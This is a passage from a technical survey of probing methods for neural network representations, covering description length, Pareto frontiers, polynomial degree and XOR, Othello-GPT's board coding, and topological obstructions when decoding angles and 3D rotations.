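| Relation between two nouns | 19 | 6,851 | 75.2 | 1.28 | 3.2 |

Compression is the length of a code that treats all classes as equally likely, divided by the length of the online code. Coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) ranks fourth by accuracy, third by bits per label and sixth by compression. Its compression is low partly because a yes-or-no label takes only one bit under the uniform code. The noun relations come last on every measure, but they also have by far the fewest labels, so the extra bits used while the probe is still learning are averaged over fewer examples.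 A fair ranking by description length would use the same number of examples for every target and compare each code's length with the target's entropy.

### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues against choosing probes by accuracy alone or by simplicity alone. With no limit on complexity, the best probe recovers whatever the original sentence determines, so its score describes the sentence more than the network. If simple probes are strictly preferred, the best representation of a word is often a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe can easily use this vector to look up the word's usual part-of-speech tag, and that lookup alone tags English with 86% accuracy.

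"Pareto Probing" trains many probes and plots their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier. For linear probes, complexity can be the rank of the weight matrix or its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. To compare probes of different kinds, the paper measures complexity by how many randomly shuffled training labels a probe can memorise. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the curve in one number.

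The results depended on the target. For part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot vectors and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, beat BERT at every nuclear norm. BERT did better at reconstructing the grammatical tree of a whole sentence, with a hypervolume of 0.57 in English compared with 0.40 for fastText. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

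Pimentel and colleagues drew these frontiers to compare representations, but a researcher could also draw one for each target decoded from a single layer. If one target's frontier is higher everywhere, that target is easier to decode at every probe complexity plotted. If two frontiers cross, the ranking depends on how complex a probe the researcher allows. Description length doesn't remove this choice, because the variational code depends on which weights the researcher treats as likely in advance, and the online code depends on the agreed architecture and training procedure.

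### The dispute over probe strength

In their earlier paper, Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe available because it gives the best estimate of mutual information, which they think probing should measure. They reject the common worry that a strong probe may have "just learned the task" instead of finding information in the network. They see no difference between the two, because a probe can learn to predict the target from the vectors only if the vectors contain information about it.

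Supporters of simple probes want to know whether the information is in a form that the network could easily use. Alain and Bengio chose linear probes because a classifier's last layer has to represent its categories in a form that a linear readout can separate. A stronger probe may combine features that the network never combines. In the Othello network, for example, a nonlinear probe could decode whether a stone is black by combining whose stone it is with whose turn it is. Its success would then be weak evidence that the network represents colour.

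Each side has a weakness. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language and nothing about BERT. They conclude that the field needs a definition of "ease of extraction", and suggest the one by Xu and colleagues as a possibility. The case for simple probes assumes that ease of use means linearity. But training rarely requires the middle layers of a network to make anything linearly separable, so a linear probe may fail on a variable that later layers can use.

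The two sides also disagreed about whether a control should randomise the labels or replace the representation, for example with random word vectors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches are equivalent as long as the control is random, so this disagreement matters less than it seemed.

A probing hierarchy needs the strongest probe to measure availability and a linear probe to measure linear accessibility. If a strong probe recovers two variables equally well and a linear probe recovers only one, the variables differ in how the layer encodes them. The strong probe's success still needs checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises caution when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails, because the MLP may be computing the property from spurious features.

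### Geometric constraints in language models

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, tested several kinds of decoder on two targets. They gave language models engineering sketches as text that listed each shape and its numerical parameters but left out the constraints on the shapes. The first target, P1, is which of seven constraints, such as parallel, tangent or concentric, holds between two shapes, if any. The second, P2, is whether the sketch as a whole has too few constraints to fix its geometry, exactly enough or too many.

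They also trained decoders directly on numerical features of the shapes. One was a linear classifier and another used gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the previous ones. The score is macro-F1, which combines missed examples and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes. The ranges cover eight models:

| Decoder and input | P1 | P2 |
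|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear, raw parameters | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| MLP, raw parameters | 0.560 | 0.612 |
| Boosted trees, raw parameters | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear, untrained networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear, pretrained networks | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

The trees show that the raw parameters contain much more information about both targets than a linear classifier can extract. Linear probes on the pretrained networks did better than the trees on P2 in all eight models, so the trees' scores aren't upper limits. The trees may not have extracted all the information in the raw parameters, or the text may contain cues that the trees' features lack.

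Pretraining raised the score for P1 by 0.174–0.220 and for P2 by only 0.041–0.051. Most of the improvement on P2 was already present in the untrained networks, whose random weights mix the input nonlinearly and give a linear probe many new features to use. For P2, these random features were nearly as useful as boosted trees. Part of P2 is easy to guess from crude properties of the sketch, such as the number of shapes, which alone gives a score of 0.419.

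For P1, random features scored well below the trees. Liang and colleagues suggest that P1 requires a representation of relative geometry that doesn't depend on where the shapes are or the order in which the text lists them, and that pretraining supplies it. Shuffling the order lowered the pretrained networks' P1 scores by 0.107–0.129, so order was a substantial cue. The shuffled scores were still 0.059–0.100 above those of untrained networks given the original order. This fits the explanation, but the experiment doesn't identify what pretraining changed. It also used only one untrained network per architecture, and the P2 labels come from a simple count that can mislabel sketches with redundant constraints.

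Pretraining can reverse the ranking once scores are adjusted for chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, P2 has the higher raw score before and after pretraining, but chance is also higher for P2. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, P1 rises from 0.46 in the untrained network to 0.68 in the pretrained one, while P2 rises from 0.52 to 0.59.

The methods also differed in how much labelled data they needed. With the full training set, boosted trees on raw parameters did about as well on P1 as linear probes on pretrained networks. With only 400 labelled pairs, the linear probes on three models scored 0.611–0.627 and the trees at most 0.484. An online code would capture this difference, which barely shows in the final scores. When prompted to name the relations directly, the models did far worse than the probes, so these results don't show that the models can use the relations.

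### Why a low score does not identify its cause

V-information, description length and the complexity frontier measure how accessible a variable is, but they don't show which feature of the activations makes it easy or hard to extract. Suppose V-information about a yes-or-no target is only 0.1 bits for linear probes with a limit on the size of their weights. This could be because the target depends mainly on whether two activations have the same sign, which no linear function captures, or because it is a linear function of activations that vary so little that the probe would need larger weights to read them.

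Changing the family of probes can distinguish these two cases. Adding products of activations to the probe's input helps in the first case, and allowing larger weights helps in the second. Pimentel and colleagues expected that comparing families of probes would eventually reveal the geometry of a representation, but they left that work to others.

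## How complicated the variable is as a function of the activations

A linear probe adds weighted activations but doesn't multiply them together, so it cannot compute whether two activations have the same sign. The degree of a target is the largest number of activations a probe would have to multiply together in any one term to compute it.

### Degree

A polynomial in the activations is a sum of terms, each of which is a number times a product of activations. The polynomial's degree is the number of factors in the longest product. For example, $3h_1 - h_2 + 5$ has degree 1, while $h_1h_2 + h_3$ and $h_1^2$ have degree 2. The degree of a target variable in a layer is the lowest degree of any polynomial that recovers it from that layer's activations. The polynomial has to equal the target if the target is a number, but for a yes-or-no question it only has to be positive for "yes" and negative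 for "no".

This sign rule lowers the degree of some variables. Let $a$ and $b$ each be $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false. The polynomial $(1+a)(1+b)/4$ equals 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise, and it has degree 2 because it contains the product $ab$. But $a+b-1$ is positive if both are true and negative otherwise, so a linear probe can decode whether both are true without error. The XOR of $a$ and $b$, which is true if exactly one of them is, has degree 2 even under the sign rule.

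### Four points on a square

Plot $a$ on the horizontal axis and $b$ on the vertical one. The four combinations are the corners of a square. A vertical line separates the corners where $a$ is true from those where it is false, and a horizontal line does the same for $b$. For XOR, a line would need two diagonally opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other side. No such line exists, because any linear function $f(a,b) = w_1a + w_2b + c$ satisfies

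$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1) = 2c.$$

If $f$ were negative at the corners where $a$ and $b$ agree and positive where they differ, one of these equal sums would be negative and the other positive.

When the variable is the XOR of two features $a$ and $b$, each ±1, a line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, by separating one corner from the rest. Linear probes fitted with least squares or cross-entropy do worse, because the corners' effects on the weights cancel out. These probes predict a constant, so their accuracy is 50%. The product $-ab$ classifies all four corners correctly.

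Adding to the layer a third activation proportional to $ab$ raises the two corners where $a$ and $b$ agree and lowers the other two, so a horizontal plane fits between the pairs. All three variables are then linearly separable, and the degree of XOR drops from 2 to 1.

Without noise, any height will do, however small. With noise, the height matters. Let the third activation be $0.25ab$, and add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the three. The probe for $a$ reads the first activation, whose two possible averages lie two standard deviations from the boundary. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy is $\Phi(1/0.5)$, or 97.7%. The probe for XOR reads the third activation and gets $\Phi(0.25/0.5)$, or 69.1%. (A tilted plane that gives up on one corner would reach 70.4%, but the usual fitting methods don't find it.)

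A decoder that reads $a$ and $b$ separately and then compares them does far better. It is right if both readings are right or both are wrong:

$$0.977^2 + 0.023^2 \approx 0.956.$$

So the layer carries both a strong XOR signal, which takes a multiplication to decode, and a weak one, which a linear probe can decode. Someone who ran only the linear probe would see 69.1% and wouldn't know that a probe with the multiplication reaches 95.6%.

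### Equal degrees, unequal scores

XOR is about the hardest degree-2 variable for a linear probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested an easier one, the area of a rectangle. They drew width $w$ and height $h$ at random between 0 and 1 and mixed them linearly into 64 noisy activations. The area $wh$ has degree 2, and a quadratic probe recovered it perfectly, but a linear probe still reached an $R^2$ of 0.853.

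The algebra explains why. Both sides average one half, so

$$wh = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(w-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(h-\tfrac12\right) + \left(w-\tfrac12\right)\left(h-\tfrac12\right).$$

A linear probe can fit every term except the last, which accounts for one seventh of the variance. The best possible linear $R^2$ is therefore 6/7, or 0.857, very close to the experimental result. If the target were the last term alone, the linear $R^2$ would be zero, even though the target's degree would be the same.

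The variable's degree therefore determines whether a linear probe can score perfectly. How far the score falls short depends on how much of the variable's variance its best linear approximation leaves unexplained, which depends on the inputs as well as the formula. So one variable of degree 2 can be among the easiest to decode with a linear probe, while another is among the hardest.

### The symmetry argument for polynomials

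Polynomials may seem an arbitrary yardstick, since a probe could use any nonlinear function. Lee and Kondor defend the choice with an argument about coordinates:

1. Take two networks that give identical output scores for every input, and let each compute those scores as a linear function of its last layer, plus constants. If the two layers have equally many activations and none is redundant, they differ only by an invertible affine map, $h' = Ah + t$.
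2. The networks' behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates. A family of probes should be able to give the same answers in both, so if it contains the function $f(h)$, it should also contain $f(Ah+t)$.
3. The family should be simple, in the sense that a fixed, finite list of functions generates all its members as weighted sums.
4. Apart from the family that contains only zero, the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree.

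For a single activation $h$, shifting $h$ by $t$ turns $h^2$ into $h^2 + 2th + t^2$, and rescaling $h$ only changes the coefficient of $h^2$, so the result is still quadratic. Shifting $h$ turns $\sin h$ into a mixture of $\sin h$ and $\cos h$, but rescaling $h$ produces $\sin 2h$, $\sin 3h$ and so on, and no finite list of functions covers them all.

The theorem is a weaker argument against MLP probes than it may seem. The first layer of an MLP can absorb any affine recoding, so MLPs of a fixed size pass step 2 and fail only step 3, because the sum of two MLPs generally needs a bigger MLP. The symmetry is also exact only at the last layer, and Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers may have different symmetries.

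Full polynomial probes quickly become large and slow to fit. For 512 activations, a quadratic has 131,841 coefficients. On one language model of that width, fitting it took 44 minutes, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe, and it was no better at telling singular from plural. A smaller alternative is a single product of two linear functions, plus a linear remainder. For the rectangle's area, this needs 196 parameters instead of the full quadratic's 2,145 and still reaches an $R^2$ of 0.984.

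### Does the degree belong to the task?

Lee and Kondor claim that the polynomial degree a probe needs depends only on the task, not on the network or layer. In one experiment on synthetic data, they embedded $a$ and $b$ in 64 activations through a random affine map and tested whether probes could tell if $a = b$. Linear probes scored 50.1% and quadratic probes 100%.

The other, circular parity, extends the square to any degree. It places $2N$ points evenly around a circle and labels them alternately 0 and 1; with $N = 2$, this is XOR again. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, probes of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance and probes of degree $N$ scored 98.5–99.5%. The proof that no polynomial of degree below $N$ can classify every point correctly resembles the one for the square. Adding up such a polynomial's values around the circle with alternating signs always gives zero, but the sum could not be zero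 if the polynomial had the right sign at every point. The chance scores again result from how the probe is fitted, since some polynomial of degree $N-1$ gets all but one of the points right.

Lee and Kondor compared layers in two language models from the Pythia family. They gave the models sentences that declared each of three letters, A, B and C, true or false, and trained linear probes to read the three truth values. These probes were perfect in every layer tested. They then used polynomials in the three probe scores to compute combinations of A, B and C. "A and B", "A and B and C" and "at least two of the three" needed only degree 1 in every layer, and XOR needed degree 2. Three-way parity, which is true if an odd number of the letters are true, needed degree 3. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative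 one, so chance is 0.5. On parity, degree 1 scored 0.42–0.48, degree 2 at most 0.68 and degree 3 at least 0.999. In general, the parity of $k$ independent bits has degree $k$ in those bits, which is why low-degree probes also fail on Wu's coin-toss masks.

The claim about layers doesn't follow. In the example of the square with the third activation, the task stays the same, but XOR has degree 2 in a layer that holds $(a, b)$ and degree 1 in a layer that holds $(a, b, 0.25ab)$. The Pythia experiment could not have detected such a difference. Its polynomials took only the scores for A, B and C as input, so the procedure discarded any separate direction for XOR before measuring the degree. Given only three reliable truth values, the measured degrees had to be 1, 2 and 3 in every layer.

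The theorem shows only that the degree stays the same if one layer is an invertible affine recoding of another. Successive layers of a network usually aren't related this way, because each applies a nonlinear function, which can create products.

In one of Lee and Kondor's experiments, the degree is fixed. They paired a subject from one sentence with a verb from another and tested whether a probe could tell if the two agreed in number. The network never processed the two words together, so neither word's vector could contain their product. When the inputs were scores from linear probes for grammatical properties, a linear function reached an AUROC of 0.73–0.76 across three model sizes, and a single product of linear functions reached 0.90–0.96. A full quadratic scored in between because it overfitted.

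### XORs in language models

Language models sometimes have a direction for XOR even when it has no obvious use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) took statements that place a city in a country, put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each, and included "not" in half of them. Linear probes on layer 14 of the language model LLaMA-2-13B decoded the name, the presence of "not", and the XOR of the two with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. If the degree were a property of the task, a linear probe could not have decoded the XOR.

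Marks then shuffled the network's weights. Probes could still decode the name and the "not", but their accuracy on XOR did not exceed the 75% that a probe can get by separating one of the four combinations from the other three. Random mixing was therefore not enough to make XOR decodable, although it had been enough for much of Liang and colleagues' sketch-constraint task.

Other people got less consistent results. One commenter on the post put the same names in front of product reviews and used a different model. Probes decoded the name and the review's sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but the XOR with at most 75%. Another commenter found that, in the smallest Pythia model, probes for the XOR exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer at one point in training. The finding is solid for the cases Marks checked, but it is unclear how well it generalizes.

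A third commenter proposed that the network computes $a$ slightly differently depending on whether $b$ is present. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions for $a$ and $b$, and let $w$ be the small shift in $u$ that $b$ causes. The activations are then

$$h = a(u + bw) + bv = au + bv + (ab)w,$$

and the last term is the third activation of the square example. On this account, XOR becomes linearly readable as a side effect of untidy computation. Marks gave more weight to a different explanation, in which the probe pools many weak signals from features that happen to correlate with combinations of $a$ and $b$. Both explanations predict a faint direction, and Marks's plots fit this. The "not" and the name showed up along the first and third directions of greatest variation, and their XOR only from the sixth onward.

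### When every question is readable

If a layer had strong directions for all such combinations, probes would decode them all about equally well. Neuroscientists measure how close a population of neurons comes to this with what Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, call shattering dimensionality. This is a linear classifier's average accuracy over all balanced dichotomies, which are the ways of dividing the experimental conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies, which on the square are $a$, $b$ and XOR. Eight conditions have 35, most of which don't match any variable a person would name.

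The same group also measured cross-condition generalisation, the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions that were absent from its training data. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a decoder trained to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then tested on blue ones. If shape and colour have directions at right angles to each other, the decoder also works well on the blue shapes.

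The square shows how the two measures can conflict. The table keeps the noise at 0.5 and varies the height of the third activation. The last column trains the probe for $a$ only on examples where $b$ is true and tests it where $b$ is false. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Height | $a$ | XOR | Average over $a$, $b$ and XOR | $a$, across conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 97.7 |
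| 0.25 | 97.7 | 69.1 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| 0.5 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 93.2 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 50.0 |

At height 1, all three variables tie, and the probe for $a$ works only under its training condition, which is that $b$ is true. In that condition $a$ and $ab$ are equal, so the probe gives the first and third activations equal weight. When $b$ is false, these activations have opposite signs and cancel, which makes the probe useless.

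*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports this kind of conflict in real neurons. During high-frequency stimulation, cortical activity spread over more dimensions and cross-condition generalisation declined.

The conflict isn't inevitable, though. With noise of 0.1 instead of 0.5, a height of 0.25 is enough to read XOR with 99.4% accuracy, and the probe for $a$ still carries over almost perfectly. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar combination in monkeys' hippocampus and prefrontal cortex and in simulated networks. Decoders for several variables generalised across conditions, and a linear classifier could still decode many other variables. Learning can also produce generalisation. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, a decoder trained to distinguish two contexts with one pair of colours also worked on a second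 pair by the end of learning.

Testing a probe under a condition absent from its training data can distinguish variables whose ordinary scores are close. At height 0.5, the probe for XOR scores only 14 points below the probe for $a$. But an XOR probe trained only where $b$ is true is right just 9% of the time where $b$ is false, because it learned to predict the opposite of $a$, and XOR equals $a$ when $b$ is false.

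### Othello-GPT

The Othello network is the best-known case where the coding of a variable affects how easily probes can decode it relative to other variables. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network, a small language model with eight layers of 512 activations, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played so far, without the rules, the board or the colours of the discs, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

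For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly and MLPs did well, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" otherwise. These are the error rates across layers:

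| Source | Probe | Classes | Network | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Untrained | 26.7–28.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 20.4–23.1 |
| Li and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | Untrained | 25.4–26.4 |
| Li and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | Trained | 1.7–11.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 25.0–37.8 |
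| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Trained | 0.4–9.1 |

The 37.8% error comes from the move embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. After that, the error never exceeds 25.6%. Nanda and colleagues list the 9.1% error under the embedding too, but it probably belongs to the first layer's output. Their probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time on the embedding, so it could not have reached 90.9% accuracy on all three classes there. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports errors that fall from 9.2% in the first layer to 0.5% in the last.

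The two codings differ by an XOR. Let $m$ be $+1$ for the current player's disc and $-1$ for the opponent's, and let $s$ be $+1$ if it is black's turn and $-1$ if it is white's. With black as $+1$ and white as $-1$, the colour of a disc is

$$\text{colour} = m \times s.$$

Colour has degree 2 in these two quantities and ownership has degree 1, which is why only the MLP probes read colour well.

The linear probes' error rate also fits this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed at random between the two colours for the rest would have an error rate of 23.5%. Their linear probes' error rates were at most about three percentage points lower, so the probes could decode which squares held discs but almost nothing about the discs' colour.

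Nanda and colleagues built the multiplication into the labels, so the probe no longer had to compute it. A linear probe's poor score on one way of labeling the facts is therefore weak evidence that the network represents those facts nonlinearly.

If researchers may pick the coding after looking at the activations, they can guarantee a perfect score by choosing any linear function of the activations as the target. The Othello result withstands this objection for two reasons. The new coding is simple and suits the game, since the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on their colours. The network also uses the directions that the probe found. Nanda and colleagues added these directions to the activations to change a disc's owner, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 wrong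 or missing moves, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which edits the activations step by step with an MLP probe, left an average of 0.12.

Outside board games, the natural coding can be harder to identify. Nanda and colleagues imagine a gravity-computing network with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and both descriptions are valid because Newton's law contains the square. The choice of coding may not change the ranking much. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe on that neuron still recovers plain distance with an $R^2$ of 0.94. For the Othello board, however, the choice moves the discs from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. For an angle, which can be coded as one number or as a sine and a cosine,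 it can determine whether a continuous probe can succeed at all.

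## What the topology of a variable allows and forbids

An angle is awkward to write as a single number, because 359° and 1° are far apart as numbers even though they are neighbouring directions. Topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with such mismatches, studies the properties of a shape that survive continuous deformation, meaning any stretching, bending or squashing that doesn't tear the shape or glue parts of it together. These properties include the number of separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A circle stays a closed loop under any such deformation, so it can't become a line segment, which has two ends.

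Topology matters for probing because linear probes and MLPs are continuous functions, meaning that small enough changes in the activations produce arbitrarily small changes in the output. The layers of a network are normally continuous too. When an object in a picture makes a full turn, the picture ends up as it began, so the activations travel around a closed loop. A target that runs from −180° to 180° has to jump from one end of its range to the other somewhere on that loop, so no continuous probe can match it exactly. This is called a topological obstruction.

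### An angle as one number

Suppose a layer has a different activation vector for every direction, and these vectors form a circle. The probe's target is the angle $\theta$ as a number in $(-\pi, \pi]$ (−180° to 180°).

1. Take two directions on either side of the cut, 179.9° and −179.9°. They are only 0.2° apart, so their activation vectors are almost equal.
2. The probe is continuous, so it gives almost the same output for both. Call that output $c$.
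3. The two targets are 359.8° apart as numbers. Wherever $c$ lies, it misses at least one of them by about 180° or more.

Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, prove that a probe that outputs an angle as a single continuous number must be wrong by half a turn somewhere. This holds even if errors are measured around the circle, so that 180° and −180° count as the same direction, and the probe is free to put the cut anywhere. Let $f(t)$ be the probe's output for angle $t$. As $t$ grows from 0 to $2\pi$, the output returns to its starting value, so the difference $f(t) - t$ falls by exactly $2\pi$. Because $f$ is continuous, the difference takes every value in between. Any interval of that length contains an odd multiple of $\pi$, and when the difference equals that multiple, the probe's answer is half a turn from the true angle.

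Making the probe larger does not avoid this. But the theorem guarantees a large error in only one direction, so the average error can still be very small. For example, a probe could return the exact angle everywhere except in a narrow window around the cut, where its output drops linearly from one end of the range to the other. For uniformly distributed angles, its $R^2$ is exactly 1 minus the window's share of the circle. A window of 3.6° takes up 1% of the circle, so $R^2$ is 0.99 although the largest error is still 180°.

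The function has to be steep inside that window, where its output changes by 99° for every degree that the object turns. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2018) cites a theorem that networks can approximate such functions as closely as desired if the error is averaged over inputs. It also cites experiments in which networks trained by gradient descent needed many neurons and iterations to fit functions with jumps, and still fitted them poorly. The obstruction might therefore be noticeable with a small MLP probe but almost undetectable with a large, well-trained one.

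### Linear probes on a circle

A linear probe cannot make a steep drop at all. Let the layer consist of two activations, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with $\theta$ uniform and no noise. The best linear prediction of $\theta$ is $2\sin\theta$, which has a variance of 2, while $\theta$ itself has a variance of $\pi^2/3$. So

$$R^2 = \frac{2}{\pi^2/3} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61.$$

The linear $R^2$ is 1 for $\cos\theta$, because it is one of the activations, and 0 for $\cos 2\theta$, because it is uncorrelated with both activations. The layer completely determines all three targets, so these differences are not due to missing information.

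Topology does no better at explaining the order. The only one of the three with an obstruction is $\theta$, and it comes second. A continuous probe can recover $\cos 2\theta$ exactly, since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, yet it comes last. Its problem is its degree, which is 2. The angle has no finite degree here. Written in sines, it is the endless sum

$$\theta = 2\left(\sin\theta - \tfrac12\sin 2\theta + \tfrac13\sin 3\theta - \dots\right),$$

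and a polynomial probe of degree $n$ can fit only the first $n$ terms:

| Degree of the probe | $R^2$ for $\cos\theta$ | $R^2$ for $\cos 2\theta$ | $R^2$ for $\theta$ | Largest error in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 180° |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 180° |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 180° |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 180° |

From degree 2 upwards, the ranking matches what topology would suggest, with the two continuous targets, $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, tied at the top and the angle below them. The topology of the circle cannot explain a ranking that puts $\cos\theta$ above $\cos 2\theta$.

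The topological obstruction helps show where a probe will go wrong. With the linear probe, 86% of the squared error in $\theta$ comes from the quarter of the circle nearest the cut. Researchers can easily test whether the cut is responsible by relabeling the same angles from 0° to 360°, which moves the cut to the opposite side of the circle, and fitting the probe again. If the large errors move with the cut, the coding of the angle caused them. If they stay where they were, the layer probably represents those directions badly.

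### Removing the obstruction

The usual fix is to train the probe on two targets, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and compute the angle from its two outputs. Both targets are continuous on the circle, and in the idealised layer a linear probe recovers both perfectly. The jump from 180° to −180° now occurs in the conversion formula, which doesn't have to be continuous. Small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the angle. If the predicted point lies within 0.1 of the true point on the unit circle, the angle is off by at most 5.7°. The conversion becomes unreliable only if the predicted point is close to the centre of the circle, which can happen when the activations leave two opposite directions equally likely and the probe averages them.

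The new coding contains the same information as the old one, as with the relabelled discs in the Othello network. It also fixes a problem with the loss function. If a probe answers 359° when the truth is 1°, ordinary squared error treats the answer as wrong by 358°, although the two angles are only 2° apart. *On Representation of 3D Rotation in the Context of Deep Learning* (2024) warns that training on this error would push a network away from nearly correct answers.

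Xiang and Li propose an alternative that keeps the single number but uses two continuous functions to estimate the angle, with a classifier choosing between them for each input. One function is wrong for directions between 120° and 240°, and the other for directions within 60° of zero. These regions don't overlap, so at least one estimate is always right. The jump now occurs when the classifier switches functions, much as a class prediction jumps when another class becomes the most probable.

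If the data leave out part of the circle, a continuous probe can recover the angle exactly, because the remaining arc has two ends, just like an interval of numbers. Zhou and colleagues mention a robotics study that achieved very low errors with a discontinuous code for 3D rotations because it limited the range of the angles and so avoided the jumps. On an arc, the angle is still not a linear function of the activations. For the layer $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, the linear $R^2$ is 0.99 when the angles are spread evenly over half the circle and 0.90 when they are spread over three quarters of it. This difference is entirely due to curvature, since neither arc has an obstruction.

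### Rotations in three dimensions

Computer graphics and robotics often describe the orientation of an object by a unit quaternion, a list of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. Every rotation has exactly two unit quaternions, $q$ and $-q$. To use quaternions as targets, researchers have to choose one of the two for each rotation, and they cannot do this continuously. A turn by an angle $t$ around a vertical axis has the quaternion

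$$q(t) = \left(\cos\tfrac{t}{2},\, 0,\, 0,\, \sin\tfrac{t}{2}\right).$$

At $t = 0$ the quaternion is $(1,0,0,0)$. After a full turn the object is back in its starting orientation, but the quaternion is $(-1,0,0,0)$.

A probe that could choose its own signs would still have this problem. Xiang and Li follow the same full turn and take the dot product of $q(t)$ with the probe's output. The probe gives the same output at the start and end, while $q(t)$ reverses its sign, so the dot product also reverses its sign and must be zero somewhere in between. When it is zero, the two quaternions describe rotations 180° apart, the largest possible error. Selecting among several functions works here as well, but it takes four, because Xiang and Li prove that for any three there is some rotation where all three are wrong by 180°.

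Zhou and colleagues show that the underlying problem is the number of dimensions, because no continuous code for all 3D rotations fits into four or fewer numbers. This rules out both quaternions and Euler angles, the three successive turns that many programs use. Continuous codes exist with five and six numbers. The six-number code consists of the first two columns of the rotation matrix, the 3 × 3 table that gives the direction of each of the object's axes after the rotation. The third column can be left out because it is the cross product of the other two.

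In one of their experiments, a small network converted rotation matrices into a given code, and a fixed formula rebuilt each matrix from the code. Training penalised only errors in the rebuilt matrix, so the network could use any signs or cuts. With quaternions and Euler angles, most errors on 100,000 test rotations were below 25°, but some reached 180°. This pattern of tolerable typical errors with a few very large ones matches the theorem's prediction. With the five- and six-number codes, no error exceeded 2°.

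Continuity wasn't the only factor that affected accuracy. When networks estimated how far a 3D model of an aeroplane had turned, the six-number code was more accurate than the five-number one, although both are continuous. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the formula for converting six numbers to five distorts the training signal. Predicting all nine entries of the matrix was also less accurate than predicting six.

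Symmetric objects create an obstruction that no code can remove. A plain rectangle on a table looks the same after half a turn, so the picture determines $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ but lacks the information to determine $\cos\theta$, for which even the best decoder has an $R^2$ of 0. If researchers accept either of the two possible angles as correct, that missing information no longer matters, but a continuous probe still fails. As it follows the rectangle through half a turn, its answer has to change by 180°, but the picture ends up the same as it began, so the answer must be the same too. Xiang and Li prove the general result for 3D objects with a finite number of symmetries, and it also holds for five- and six-number codes. For the rectangle, the remedy is to use $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$ as the targets.

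It can be hard to tell from orientation errors alone whether an object's symmetry or the code used for its orientation caused them. The PoseCNN paper, which describes a network that estimates the orientation of objects in photographs, reports many errors between 90° and 180° and attributes them mainly to symmetric objects. Zhou and colleagues reply that such errors were also common for objects without symmetry, and that the quaternion code could be one cause. Either symmetry or the code could also explain the poor scores for a block's orientation in LeWorldModel.

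### Weekdays in a language model

Language models contain circles too. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, and the months likewise. To locate the circle in a layer, they reduced the activations to their five directions of greatest variation and fitted a linear probe with the targets

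$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of the day.

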